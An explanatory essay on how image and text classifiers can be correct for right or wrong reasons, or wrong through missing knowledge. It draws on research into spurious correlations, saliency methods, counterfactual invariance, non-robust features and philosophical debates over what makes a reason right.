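# Right reasons, wrong reasons and missing knowledge in classifier decisions

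## The three categories and the terms they rest on

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, to one of a set of classes. Developers normally train one by giving a program thousands of examples, each with a label that gives the correct class. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers then measure its accuracy, the share of correct outputs on examples that were not used in training. Accuracy doesn't measure what the classifier used to reach its answers, so two classifiers with the same accuracy can use completely different information.

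A hypothetical classifier that names the type of room in a photograph labels one kitchen "kitchen" because of the oven and the sink. It labels another "kitchen" because of an estate agent's logo in the corner, since most of the kitchens in its training data came from that agent's listings and few of the other rooms did. *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) gives a published example of a third kitchen, which a classifier called a conference room. An analysis of which pixels had influenced the output pointed to a chair and the ceiling, but not to the microwave, oven, counter or sink, which were all in plain view.

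The oven-and-sink decision is correct for a right reason, the logo decision is correct for a wrong reason, and the conference-room decision is an error caused by missing knowledge. The first two count equally toward accuracy, although the logo classifier will start to fail on another agent's kitchens. The conference-room error needs a different remedy, probably more training examples in which ovens and sinks determine the correct label.

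### The vocabulary

A *right reason* is evidence that the model used and that people competent at the task accept as relevant to the answer. An oven in the picture is not the classifier's reason unless it affected the output. A *spurious cue* is a feature that goes with the class in the training data, like the logo, but that competent people do not accept as evidence for it. A model that relies on a spurious cue has a *wrong reason*, which many researchers call a *shortcut*. *Missing knowledge* is a concept that the task requires and the model did not learn, which causes it to make errors. A *concept* is any feature that a person can name, such as an oven, a colour or a relation between objects. Relations are included because objects alone can mislead. In an example from Sharifi Noorian and colleagues, a sink suggests a kitchen when it is next to an oven and a bathroom when it is next to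 a mirror.

Most classifiers attach a *confidence* to each output, a number for how strongly the model favours that class. In another of their examples, a classifier called a kitchen a bathroom with 85 per cent confidence. An input on which the model is wrong with high confidence is an *unknown unknown*, because the user can't tell from the output that it may be wrong. High confidence also doesn't show that the model had a right reason, since a logo can produce it as easily as an oven. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Spurious cues often do no visible harm until a shift occurs. The logo, for example, works as long as new kitchens carry it.

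A classifier's output does not reveal what the classifier used, so researchers have to estimate it. An *attribution* is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and a *saliency map* shows these scores on an image. One common attribution is the input gradient, which measures for each pixel how much the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Another comes from LIME, a method that needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. As Teso and Kersting (2018) describe in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, LIME makes many variants of the input with some parts present and others absent, collects the classifier's output on each, and fits a weighted sum that approximates those outputs near the original input. Parts with positive weights pushed the output towards the class, and parts with negative weights pushed it away.

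An attribution can be wrong, and there are two standards for judging it. *Plausibility* is how well an explanation matches the reason people expect. *Faithfulness* (some papers say *fidelity*) is how well it matches what determined the model's output. A saliency map that highlighted the oven in the logo kitchen would be plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlighted the logo would be faithful, though most people would find it implausible.

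In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) joined four measurements of flowers to a set of tumour measurements, so that a neural network could get the answer from either source. The network's average accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network depended on them. LIME nevertheless identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Anyone who took the task for cancer diagnosis would have found that explanation plausible. Ross and colleagues suspect that LIME does unusually badly on continuous measurements like these, and input gradients did better on the same data.

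A *rationale* is the part of an input, or the statement, that a person or model gives to justify a label. Someone who outlines the oven and the sink in an image has given a rationale for the label "kitchen". *Explanation-guided training* trains a model on human rationales as well as labels, with the aim of changing which evidence the model uses.

### Where the categories come from

People worried about right answers from the wrong source before there were computers. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and in 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no fraud. Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. As Lisa van der Linden retells in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to the questioner's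 tiny involuntary movements.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues gave the horse's name to classifiers of the same sort. The phrase "right for the right reasons" was already in use. Ross and colleagues had defined it in 2017 by two conditions: the rules the model has learned must generalise well, and they must conform to what experts know about the problem. Their definition applies to a whole model, so it does not sort single decisions. A year later, Teso and Kersting sorted these into three cases, for a system that shows a user each prediction together with an explanation. If both are correct, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If the prediction is correct but the explanation is wrong, the user corrects the explanation. *Making deep neural networks right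 for the right scientific reasons* (2020) repeats these cases and names "right for the wrong reasons" as the method's main target.

That scheme does not include missing knowledge, a category that comes from the contrast Sharifi Noorian and colleagues drew in 2022 between what a model *should know* and what it *really knows*. In their method, some people list the concepts that identify a scene, and others name the concepts that a saliency map highlights. Comparing the two gives a short formula for each error. ⟨Kitchen, (−) oven, Conference Room⟩ means that the classifier labelled a kitchen as a conference room because it missed the oven. ⟨Conference Room, (+) sofa, Living Room⟩ means that it labelled a conference room as a living room because of a sofa. The notation covers only errors, so it cannot record a correct answer based on a logo.

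The three-way sorting therefore combines two lines of work, taking right and wrong reasons for correct answers from one and missing knowledge from the other. The closest to a single source is *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, by Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022). They built faults into a bird classifier to watch 18 practitioners look for them, and they distinguished relevant but incomplete features from spurious ones. Either fault can produce wrong outputs, which they call an explicit failure, or correct outputs, which they call an implicit failure.

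The study illustrates the combinations with birds. A classifier that identifies the pine grosbeak by its red colour gets the males right but fails on the yellow females. One that identifies the monk parakeet by green alone still gets it right, as long as no other class is green. A classifier that relies on a cactus to recognise the gila woodpecker makes errors when the cactus is absent, while one that relies on water to recognise the hooded merganser keeps working if the test pictures also have water in them. Practitioners in the study did not think of implicit failures until the researchers prompted them, which is some evidence that people who debug classifiers tend to stop looking once the answers are correct.

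### Crossing the answer with the reason

Once the reason counts separately from the answer, there are four combinations.

| | The model used accepted evidence | The model used a spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct prediction** | Oven and sink, so "kitchen": correct for a right reason | Agent's logo, so "kitchen": correct for a wrong reason |
| **Wrong prediction** | Oven and sink, yet "laundry room": outside the three categories | Agent's logo on a photograph of a bathroom, so "kitchen": outside the three categories |

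Missing knowledge has no cell of its own because it is a cause of errors, and it can cause those in either cell of the lower row. *Faulty or Ready?*, a later study by Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), borrows a distinction from software engineering between a *failure*, which is an observable difference between what a system does and what it should do, and a *bug*, which is the cause. A wrong label is a failure. Missing knowledge and reliance on a spurious cue are both bugs, and they can both contribute to the same failure.

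The kitchen classified as a conference room looks like such a case. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues call the chair and the ceiling irrelevant, which they are to whether the room is a kitchen, but a chair is reasonable, if weak, evidence for a conference room. The classifier erred by giving the chair weight when an oven and a sink indicated a kitchen. The same decision can therefore be classed either as relying on a spurious feature, the chair, or as missing knowledge about the oven.

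*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes a table with the same layout, called the reasonability matrix. The classifier labelled photographs as showing a man or a woman. Annotators looked at a saliency map for each photograph and judged whether the highlighted area contained the details needed to classify the person, and whether it contained details unrelated to the task. The evidence was "reasonable" only if they answered yes to the first question and no to the second. The counts for the baseline classifier on 750 test photographs were as follows.

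| | Reasonable evidence | Unreasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 306 | 310 |
| **Inaccurate** | 33 | 101 |

The classifier labelled 82 per cent of the photographs correctly. If the annotators and the maps are reliable, it labelled only 41 per cent correctly from reasonable evidence, and just over half of its correct answers relied at least partly on something like a bicycle beside the person.

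### What the three categories leave out

The 101 photographs in the lower right-hand cell include errors that a spurious cue may have caused. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain the mechanism with a dog detector. If balls appear more often in training pictures with dogs than in those without, the detector may come to rely on the ball and report a dog when a picture shows only a ball. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a model predicted "shower curtain" from the look of a bathroom that had no curtain. A missing cue can also cause errors. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that a classifier trained mostly on ships afloat might reject a ship in dry dock. Such a model is usually "right for the wrong reason", but the same bug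 sometimes makes it wrong. Applying "wrong reasons" only to correct answers would therefore put one bug in two categories.

Errors made from the right evidence are more contentious. Teso and Kersting held that when a prediction is wrong, its explanation is "necessarily wrong", which would leave the lower left-hand cell empty, but Gao and colleagues put 33 photographs in it. In their example, the saliency map covers a man's beard, but the classifier still gets the label wrong. They suggest that the training data may have held too few similar pictures, which would be missing knowledge combined with good evidence.

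Teso and Kersting probably mean something different by a "reason" than Gao and colleagues do. In Teso and Kersting's system, an explanation is a set of weights for and against a label, so it is natural to say that some of the weights must be wrong if they add up to the wrong label. For Gao and colleagues, the reason is a region of the picture, and a classifier can use the right region and still predict the wrong label. A saliency map shows which region the classifier used, but not how it got from that region to a label.

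Mixed evidence is a problem in the top row of the table. A classifier may use the oven and the logo together, and Ross and colleagues found in a small artificial task that a network could learn a hybrid of two rules across a wide range of training settings. The reasonability matrix has no middle category. Evidence is unreasonable if the map covers even one recognisable object from the context, however much of the person it also covers. The 310 accurate but unreasonable photographs therefore include some that were classified for entirely bad reasons and others that were classified for partly good ones.

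Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, replaced the yes-or-no judgement with measurements of overlap. Let *S* be the set of features that an attribution method marks as important to the model, and *G* the set that a person has marked as the right evidence. They compute three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- overall overlap, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G* ∪ *S*|
- the share of the human's evidence that the model used, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|
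- the share of the model's evidence that the human accepts, |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|

High and low scores, crossed with correct and wrong predictions, give eight cases. The examples come from a network that classifies everyday photographs.

| Overlap of model's and human's evidence | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | *Human aligned*: a trailer truck, from almost the whole truck | *Confuser*: a picture with the label "moped", called a motor scooter |
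| Model used only part of the human's evidence | *Sufficient subset*: a tractor, from its tyre | *Insufficient subset*: a shopping cart, called a whippet because of the two dogs in it |
| Model used the human's evidence and much else | *Context dependent*: a streetcar, from the car and the tracks | *Context confusion*: a trailer truck, called a harvester because of the field next to it |
| Little or no overlap | *Sufficient context*: a snowmobile, from a helmet | *Distractor*: a moped, called a church because of the church behind it |

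This accommodates both mixed and incomplete evidence. The added detail has a drawback, as the shopping cart example shows. The human evidence for these photographs was a rectangle round the labelled object. The dogs' faces lay inside the cart's rectangle, so they counted towards the score as evidence for a cart, though no person would treat them that way.

The label itself may be at fault when the network calls a moped a motor scooter. Boggust and colleagues treat that picture as having an ambiguous label, and the moped in front of the church as a picture with two objects but only one label. Such cases are common in ImageNet, the large photograph collection that both examples come from. For *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), five crowd workers judged whether the predicted class was relevant to each picture that a network had supposedly misclassified. All five judged it relevant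 for 27.14 per cent of these pictures. "Relevant" is a lenient test, since in most cases the predicted object was simply present along with the labelled one. Even so, a good share of the lower row in any such table may be acceptable answers, and looking for missing knowledge behind them would be a mistake.

### Two questions behind every assignment

Anyone who puts a decision in one of these cells has to establish what the model used and who decides whether it was the right thing to use.

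An account of what the model used is only as reliable as the attribution method behind it. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge research that casts doubt on saliency methods but treat it as a separate problem. The annotators for the reasonability matrix also judged maps, so if those maps misplaced the evidence, the count of 310 is wrong however careful the annotators were. Claims of missing knowledge are even weaker. A map that doesn't highlight the oven suggests that the oven had little influence on this output, but the model may still have learned about ovens and failed to apply that knowledge here.

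The answer to the other question, who decides, can change the numbers a great deal. Before the test described above, a single annotator applied the same two questions to the base classifier's maps for 750 other photographs and found 232 unreasonable, or 31 per cent. On the test photographs, a majority of the three annotators found 411 unreasonable, or 55 per cent. By subtraction, 63 of the 119 errors in the earlier round came from reasonable evidence, compared with 33 of 134 in the later one. The 55 per cent figure plainly does not depend on the classifier alone, but the gap between the rounds does not measure disagreement between people, because the photographs differed and the classifier had some further training in between. The three annotators, who had all watched the same 15-minute instruction video, agreed well with one another.

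Experts face this difficulty too. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, and counted the outlined lesion as the right evidence. In some correct predictions, the classifier had used both the lesion and the skin around it. The dermatologist found these interesting and did not object, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented border. The dermatologist also wondered whether the model was picking up changes too subtle for doctors to see. In other pictures, the classifier had relied on outlying skin or stray objects in the frame without using the lesion. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many of those there were.

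## Arguments over what makes a reason right

The dermatologist who accepted the skin around a lesion as evidence, but not stray objects in the frame, was applying some standard. Perhaps the skin counted because it has something to do with cancer, because doctors look at it too, or because it will be just as informative at another clinic. A cue that meets one of these standards usually meets the others, so people seldom have to choose between them, but they start to argue when a cue meets one and fails another.

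### Four standards in use

In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) counted how often researchers appeal to each standard. They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They drew 200 of these at random, kept the 49 that were relevant and not low-quality preprints, and added 16 more from reference lists. Both authors read these 65 papers, noted the reasons each gave for objecting to spurious correlations, and grouped the reasons under four standards. They then screened the other 513 papers with a research assistant and applied the same standards to the 222 that passed, which brought the sample to 287.

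| Standard | A model should use only correlations that... | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on data it has not seen | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

A paper could count towards several standards. Only 12 papers (4 per cent) used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause rather than because one thing affects the other.

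The readers found no further standard in the second round, which Bell and Wang take as a sign that the four cover the dominant views. This support is weaker than it seems, because the readers already had the four standards when they began. The search terms would also miss papers that call the same problem "dataset bias" or "Clever Hans" behaviour. The counts record how researchers justify their work in print, so they can't show which standard is best.

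Relevance comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a reason, but it depends on the task, and a list of classes often describes the task badly. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", in which an angler poses with a fish. ImageNet has classes for "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person". The angler therefore counts as irrelevant, but the same pixels would be the evidence if the list included either of those missing classes.

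One advantage of generalizability is that developers can measure it by testing the model on new data. But no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. A cue that still works in another city, for example, may fail on another continent. The standard therefore means little unless researchers specify which data the model must handle, and Bell and Wang found that they rarely do.

Human reasoning is a plausible standard for a classifier's reasons because people are the only systems known to do many of these tasks well. But human perception varies. Most psychological research has used participants from Western, educated and rich societies, and some findings about vision change substantially when researchers repeat the studies elsewhere. Developers also often want a system that does better than people, which may require it to work differently.

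Harmfulness is the only one of the four criteria that concerns the effects on people. By this criterion, a reason can be wrong even when it rests on a real correlation. For example, most nurses are women, but a system that returns only women when a user asks for a picture of a nurse can still be accused of reinforcing a stereotype.

Defining a right reason as evidence that competent people accept combines relevance with a mild form of human-likeness. People need only judge the evidence, not use it themselves, so a dermatologist can accept a sign that no dermatologist looks for. Other definitions mix the standards less deliberately. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. They also describe such attributes as non-essential, and say they are called "spurious" because they tend to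 change when the data shift. An attribute that was literally non-predictive would be harmless, since a model would gain nothing by learning it. Ye and colleagues presumably mean that the attribute stops predicting the label outside the training data. That is the generalizability standard, while "non-essential" belongs to relevance.

### Four cues on which to try them

Applying the standards to particular cues takes judgement, and some of these entries are open to dispute.

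| Cue, and the label it goes with | Relevant to the task? | Holds on new data? | Would a person use it? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal token on a chest X-ray, "pneumonia" | No | No, hospitals place tokens differently | No | No, patients may get wrong diagnoses |
| Water in the picture, "ship" | Only as context | Mostly, but not in dry dock | Yes, for a distant or blurred ship | Usually |
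| Woman's face, "blond hair" | No | Only where blond men are rare | Not if the hair is in view | Disputed |
| Mention of a minority group, "toxic comment" | Not by itself | Yes, in much online text | As a prompt to read closely | No, innocent comments get blocked |

Technicians put tokens on patients before an X-ray, and a classifier that was supposed to find pneumonia learned to detect the tokens instead. This example may be so popular because the token fails every standard for a right reason, so an author who uses it never has to say which standard they are applying.

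The hair example comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which women make up 95 per cent of the people with blond hair. Researchers call the correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, but Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm. In the comment example, the correlation is stable because some minorities do receive a great deal of online abuse, so a classifier gains accuracy by learning it. But the classifier then penalises harmless comments that mention those groups, and toxicity detectors have rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. Anyone who defines a wrong reason as one that fails on new data would have no grounds for calling this one wrong.

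The standards divide most evenly over water behind a ship. Water isn't part of a ship, but it is good evidence for one, and a person who sees a grey smudge on the horizon relies on it. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) accept in *Spawrious* that people use context too, but they consider a background cue harmful when it alone is enough to produce the label with no such object in the picture. By that threshold, a classifier can give water a little weight without harm, as long as it doesn't call an empty sea a ship. The verdict then depends on how heavily the model uses the cue, which seems right for photographs of objects. The threshold is harder to apply where the class isn't an object, as in judging whether a review is favourable.

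### The causal definition

Causation looks like a way out of these disagreements, because whether one thing causes another doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea into a requirement on classifiers. Let *X* be the input, *f* the classifier, and *Z* some information that should not influence the output, such as the type of food in a restaurant review. *X*(*z*) is the input as it would have been if *Z* had had the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. The classifier is *counterfactually invariant* to *Z* if, for all values *z* and *z*′ (and ignoring cases of zero probability),

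*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)).

The prediction should not change when only the cue changes. A sentiment classifier, which predicts whether a text is favourable, should give the same output for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

The best argument for this definition is that correlations alone cannot pick out the spurious cues, as Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, showed with an artificial language of restaurant reviews. Each sentence names a food and then praises or criticises it. The chance of each combination depends on a number α between −1 and 1:

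- pizza with praise, or sushi with criticism: (1 + α)/4 each
- pizza with criticism, or sushi with praise: (1 − α)/4 each

If α is 0.6, the first two combinations have a probability of 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each, so four out of five pizza sentences are favourable. The word "pizza" then predicts a favourable review, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change what the reviewer thought. In another town α might be negative, and a classifier that had learned to associate "pizza" with favourable reviews would fail.

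A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose that reviewers use negation half the time, whatever their opinion, so that "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common in favourable reviews, as are "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" in unfavourable ones. "Delicious" then appears equally often in both kinds of review, so by itself it predicts nothing, yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the meaning of any sentence it appears in. Eisenstein was answering a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language task. His example shows that correlation and causation can each occur without the other. He concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject matter.

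Veitch and colleagues also connect the causal standard to generalizability. They consider a new setting in which the causal relations are the same and only the non-causal association between *Z* and the label has changed. Under further assumptions, the invariant classifier with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error of any invariant classifier in the new setting. This gives developers who care only about accuracy a reason to want invariance.

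This approach requires the developer to know a good deal about causes already. Nobody can observe what the same customer would have written in a review after eating somewhere else. Testers can swap one name for another, but a general method for reversing the sentiment of a whole document is much harder to build. Veitch and colleagues say that it is impossible to check invariance directly with ordinary data, so they derive weaker conditions that such data can test. The right condition depends on the direction of causation.

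One example is a classifier that predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful. The text causes the label, because readers respond to what they read. The designers want the classifier to ignore whether the review is favourable, but favourable reviews and helpful votes are correlated because people who buy books are happier and also vote more readily. An invariant classifier's outputs will have the same distribution for favourable and unfavourable reviews. Another example is a classifier that predicts a film's star rating from a review and should ignore the film's genre. Here the label causes the text, because the reviewer's opinion came first. An invariant classifier's outputs will have the same distribution across genres only among reviews with the same star rating. These two conditions are generally incompatible. A developer who gets the direction of causation wrong may leave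 the classifier dependent on what it should ignore, or throw away useful information.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that satisfying even the correct statistical independence condition puts no limit on how far a classifier can depart from invariance. But Veitch and colleagues found that enforcing the condition worked well in their text experiments, so it may be a useful guide in practice, though not a test of invariance.

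Two further objections concern the definition itself. It is strict about context, so a person who recognises a distant ship partly by the water would fail it, since the ship would still be a ship in a dry dock. Bell and Wang give a similar case from astronomy, in which the tidal range predicts how bright the night will be because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is still dependable.

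The definition also doesn't cover how a model uses a genuine cause. In Eisenstein's language, "wasn't" affects the meaning of a sentence just as "delicious" does, so both words count as genuine causes under the causal standard. A classifier that treated every "wasn't" as a sign of an unfavourable review would rely on a genuine cause in the wrong way. Researchers became interested in spurious cues in language partly because classifiers that should have compared two sentences made a similar mistake, taking a negation as a sign that the sentences contradicted each other.

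Someone also has to choose *Z*. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that whether a dependence is spurious is a judgement for each analyst, and that using a film's genre to predict sentiment may be reasonable in some applications. Once someone has decided that a classifier should ignore a cue, their definition gives a precise test of whether it does.

### Evidence that people cannot see

People must also be able to name a cue before they can choose to rule it out. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave evidence that image classifiers rely on features that nobody has named, because nobody can see them. They were trying to explain *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. They proposed that these small changes alter features that are real evidence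 of an image's class. Many researchers had instead regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions caused by noise in the training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if it is correlated with the label:

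E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

E stands for the average over the data. A useful feature is *robust* if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an adversary may make:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this condition is *non-robust*. It predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but an invisible change to a picture can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, so it does not favour robust ones.

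To find out whether non-robust features can support a classifier by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the following steps.

1. They trained a classifier in the ordinary way on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a new class. In one version they picked it at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every dog became a "cat".
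3. They altered the photograph very slightly, until the classifier from step 1 gave it the new class.
4. They replaced the old label with the new one. A person looking at the result would see an ordinary dog with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on these altered photographs alone.
6. They tested it on the original test photographs, which they had neither altered nor relabelled.

The test accuracies were as follows. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score about 10 per cent.

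| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifiers had learned to recognise dogs from a training set in which every dog appeared to have the wrong label. The fixed-rule version is more impressive, despite its lower scores. Its training set always paired the visible shape of a dog with the label "cat", so a classifier that relied on shape would have called the test dogs cats. Its correct answers therefore came from something other than shape.

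Other researchers repeated the experiments and largely confirmed the results, but disagreed about what they meant. Eric Wallace objected that the new labels came from a classifier trained on correct labels, so its knowledge could have passed to the new model. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that knowledge, which was their point. Gabriel Goh showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations in the random version had also let through a small amount of robust information. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the fixed-rule version controls for this, since any robust information there points to the wrong class. Their reply seems sound, and it makes the fixed-rule version's 43.7 per cent a more reliable figure than the random version's 63.3.

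If the result stands, people's ability to recognize a feature is a poor test of whether it is real evidence. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. They conclude that as long as models rely on features people don't recognize, an explanation cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. A method that produces tidy maps of ears and tails may do so by leaving out part of what the model used. The argument may also apply beyond animal photographs, since some medical classifiers appear to use signals that clinicians cannot see.

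In his reply, *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that both sides had overlooked the possibility that the non-robust features might be *artefacts*, rather than noise or patterns in the world. An artefact is a regular pattern that an instrument creates when it interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener would conclude that the horn had changed. The drop is an artefact of motion, but it is also informative. Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast something is approaching.

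An artefact can therefore predict well and still mislead, depending on its use. Buckner's other example comes from signal processing. When engineers approximate an abrupt jump by adding smooth waves together, the result overshoots beside the jump, and adding more waves never quite removes the overshoot. The overshoot marks the jump's position well but gives the wrong value for the signal there. It might help someone measure the rhythm of a heartbeat, but it could lead someone calibrating a pacemaker to the heart's voltage to make a serious mistake. Buckner concludes that scientists should be suspicious of these features until they understand where they come from, but should not discard them.

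He also acknowledges that a neural network might detect real patterns in a photograph's pixels that people cannot perceive, just as many animals with four types of colour receptor see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people can't. To tell real patterns from artefacts, he suggests analysing the same data with many different methods, since a feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They trained five network designs on the altered photographs, and adversarial examples from the original model most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those photographs. This suggests that different networks pick up the same features, although networks that share basic principles could also share an artefact.

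Human recognition has a deeper defence, which Buckner takes from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine. Goodman invented the colour "grue", which means green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", so the observations cannot show which is right. Correct labels likewise cannot show which concepts a model uses, a limit that other researchers have proved formally. Quine answered that evolution had shaped human perception to pick out features like green because ancestors who could track them survived. On this view, the features people notice have a long history of success, while those only a classifier can detect have been tested only on a test set. The defence works well for the sorts of objects that mattered to human survival. It is much weaker for X-rays or proteins, and Quine himself expected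 mature sciences to abandon their intuitive categories.

Buckner describes a study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess from a list which label a computer would choose. People guessed correctly well above chance. The images came from several methods, and some consisted of patterns that anyone could see, so the study does not show that people can detect the tiny changes in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs. It does suggest that the line between features people can see and features they can't is less sharp than it seems.

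### Whether tested accuracy is enough

One response to uncertainty about which features deserve trust is to judge a classifier only by its results. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors have long prescribed effective drugs without knowing how they work, and careful trials justify the practice. He argued that it would be odd to require an explanation for a diagnostic program's output when nobody requires one for a drug's effects. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) based the argument on *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. They argue that a doctor can have good grounds for believing an opaque program's output if there is good evidence that the program is reliable, including tests against known results, checks of robustness, a record of past successes and failures, and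 expert knowledge. They add that reliability alone doesn't settle whether a doctor ought to act on the output.

Reliabilists object to the kitchen classifier that uses an estate agent's logo because it will fail on other agents' kitchens. If it only ever processes that agent's listings, it may be perfectly trustworthy on this view. Reliabilism also easily accommodates features that people can't see and dependable correlations such as the one between the tide and the moonlight. It does not require anyone to settle what relevance means or to assume that human perception is the best guide. The alternative can lead to deaths if a hospital turns down the more accurate of two programs because its evidence looks strange.

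The usual reply is that a test measures accuracy only for the kind of data in the test. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes a system that found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. The correlation was real, probably because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. A program that rated them as low-risk would have done well on past records. But if a hospital had used the ratings to give asthmatic patients less treatment, it would have removed what made the ratings accurate. No test on the old records could have revealed this problem, but a doctor who knew the program's reason would have been suspicious at once.

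A reliabilist can answer that the testing was inadequate, and that a proper trial would have put the program to use and counted the outcomes, as drug trials do. This is a fair answer, and it narrows the disagreement to how anyone knows which tests to run. The next hospital may differ from the last in endless ways, and a developer who knows only a classifier's accuracy has to guess which differences to test. Knowing that the classifier relies on a metal token would let the developer check hospitals that place the token differently. Reasons can therefore matter even to someone who cares only about reliability, because they help predict where the classifier will fail. How much they matter probably depends on how stable the setting is and how easily mistakes are detected.

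Knowing a classifier's reason does not always show whether the reason is right. Zerilli points out that a system may rely on a correlation that seems to make no sense and that existing knowledge can neither explain nor explain away. He thinks it would be rash to dismiss the finding just because it is counter-intuitive. Nobody yet knows whether such a correlation is a right reason, and the division into right reasons and spurious cues has no category for unresolved cases.

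### Whether a classifier has reasons at all

So far the word "reason" has covered two different things. A judge's reasons for a sentence are considerations the judge takes to support it, while the reasons for a landslide are just its causes. A classifier's reasons might be of either kind, and if they are just causes, calling them "right" or "wrong" could be a mistake.

Zerilli defends treating classifiers like the judge, at least when someone needs to assess a decision. He builds on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The standard example is a chess computer. We can predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, then working out which moves would be sensible. Calculating the move from the electric currents or millions of lines of code would be far too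 laborious.

Zerilli's argument begins from how people judge one another. When a council bans tall buildings, people assess the considerations that persuaded the majority, without examining the councillors' brains. A neural network, like a brain, is too complex to follow step by step, and it often does a job that a person did before. He therefore sees no reason to demand a deeper explanation of the network than of the person, as long as the explanation is brief enough to understand and predicts what the system will do in other cases.

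One of his examples is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. In terms of beliefs, it took snow as a sign of a wolf, saw snow, and concluded that the animal was a wolf. Snow isn't a property of wolves, so the reason is spurious and the decision is unjustified. One can judge this without knowing anything about the network's internal connections.

Zerilli holds that something in a network plays the same role in predicting its behaviour as a belief plays in predicting a person's, and that assessing a decision requires no more than that. He considers the word "belief" more than a metaphor here, but does not claim that networks literally have beliefs. He allows exceptions, such as when an explanation fails to predict well or when engineers need to repair a fault.

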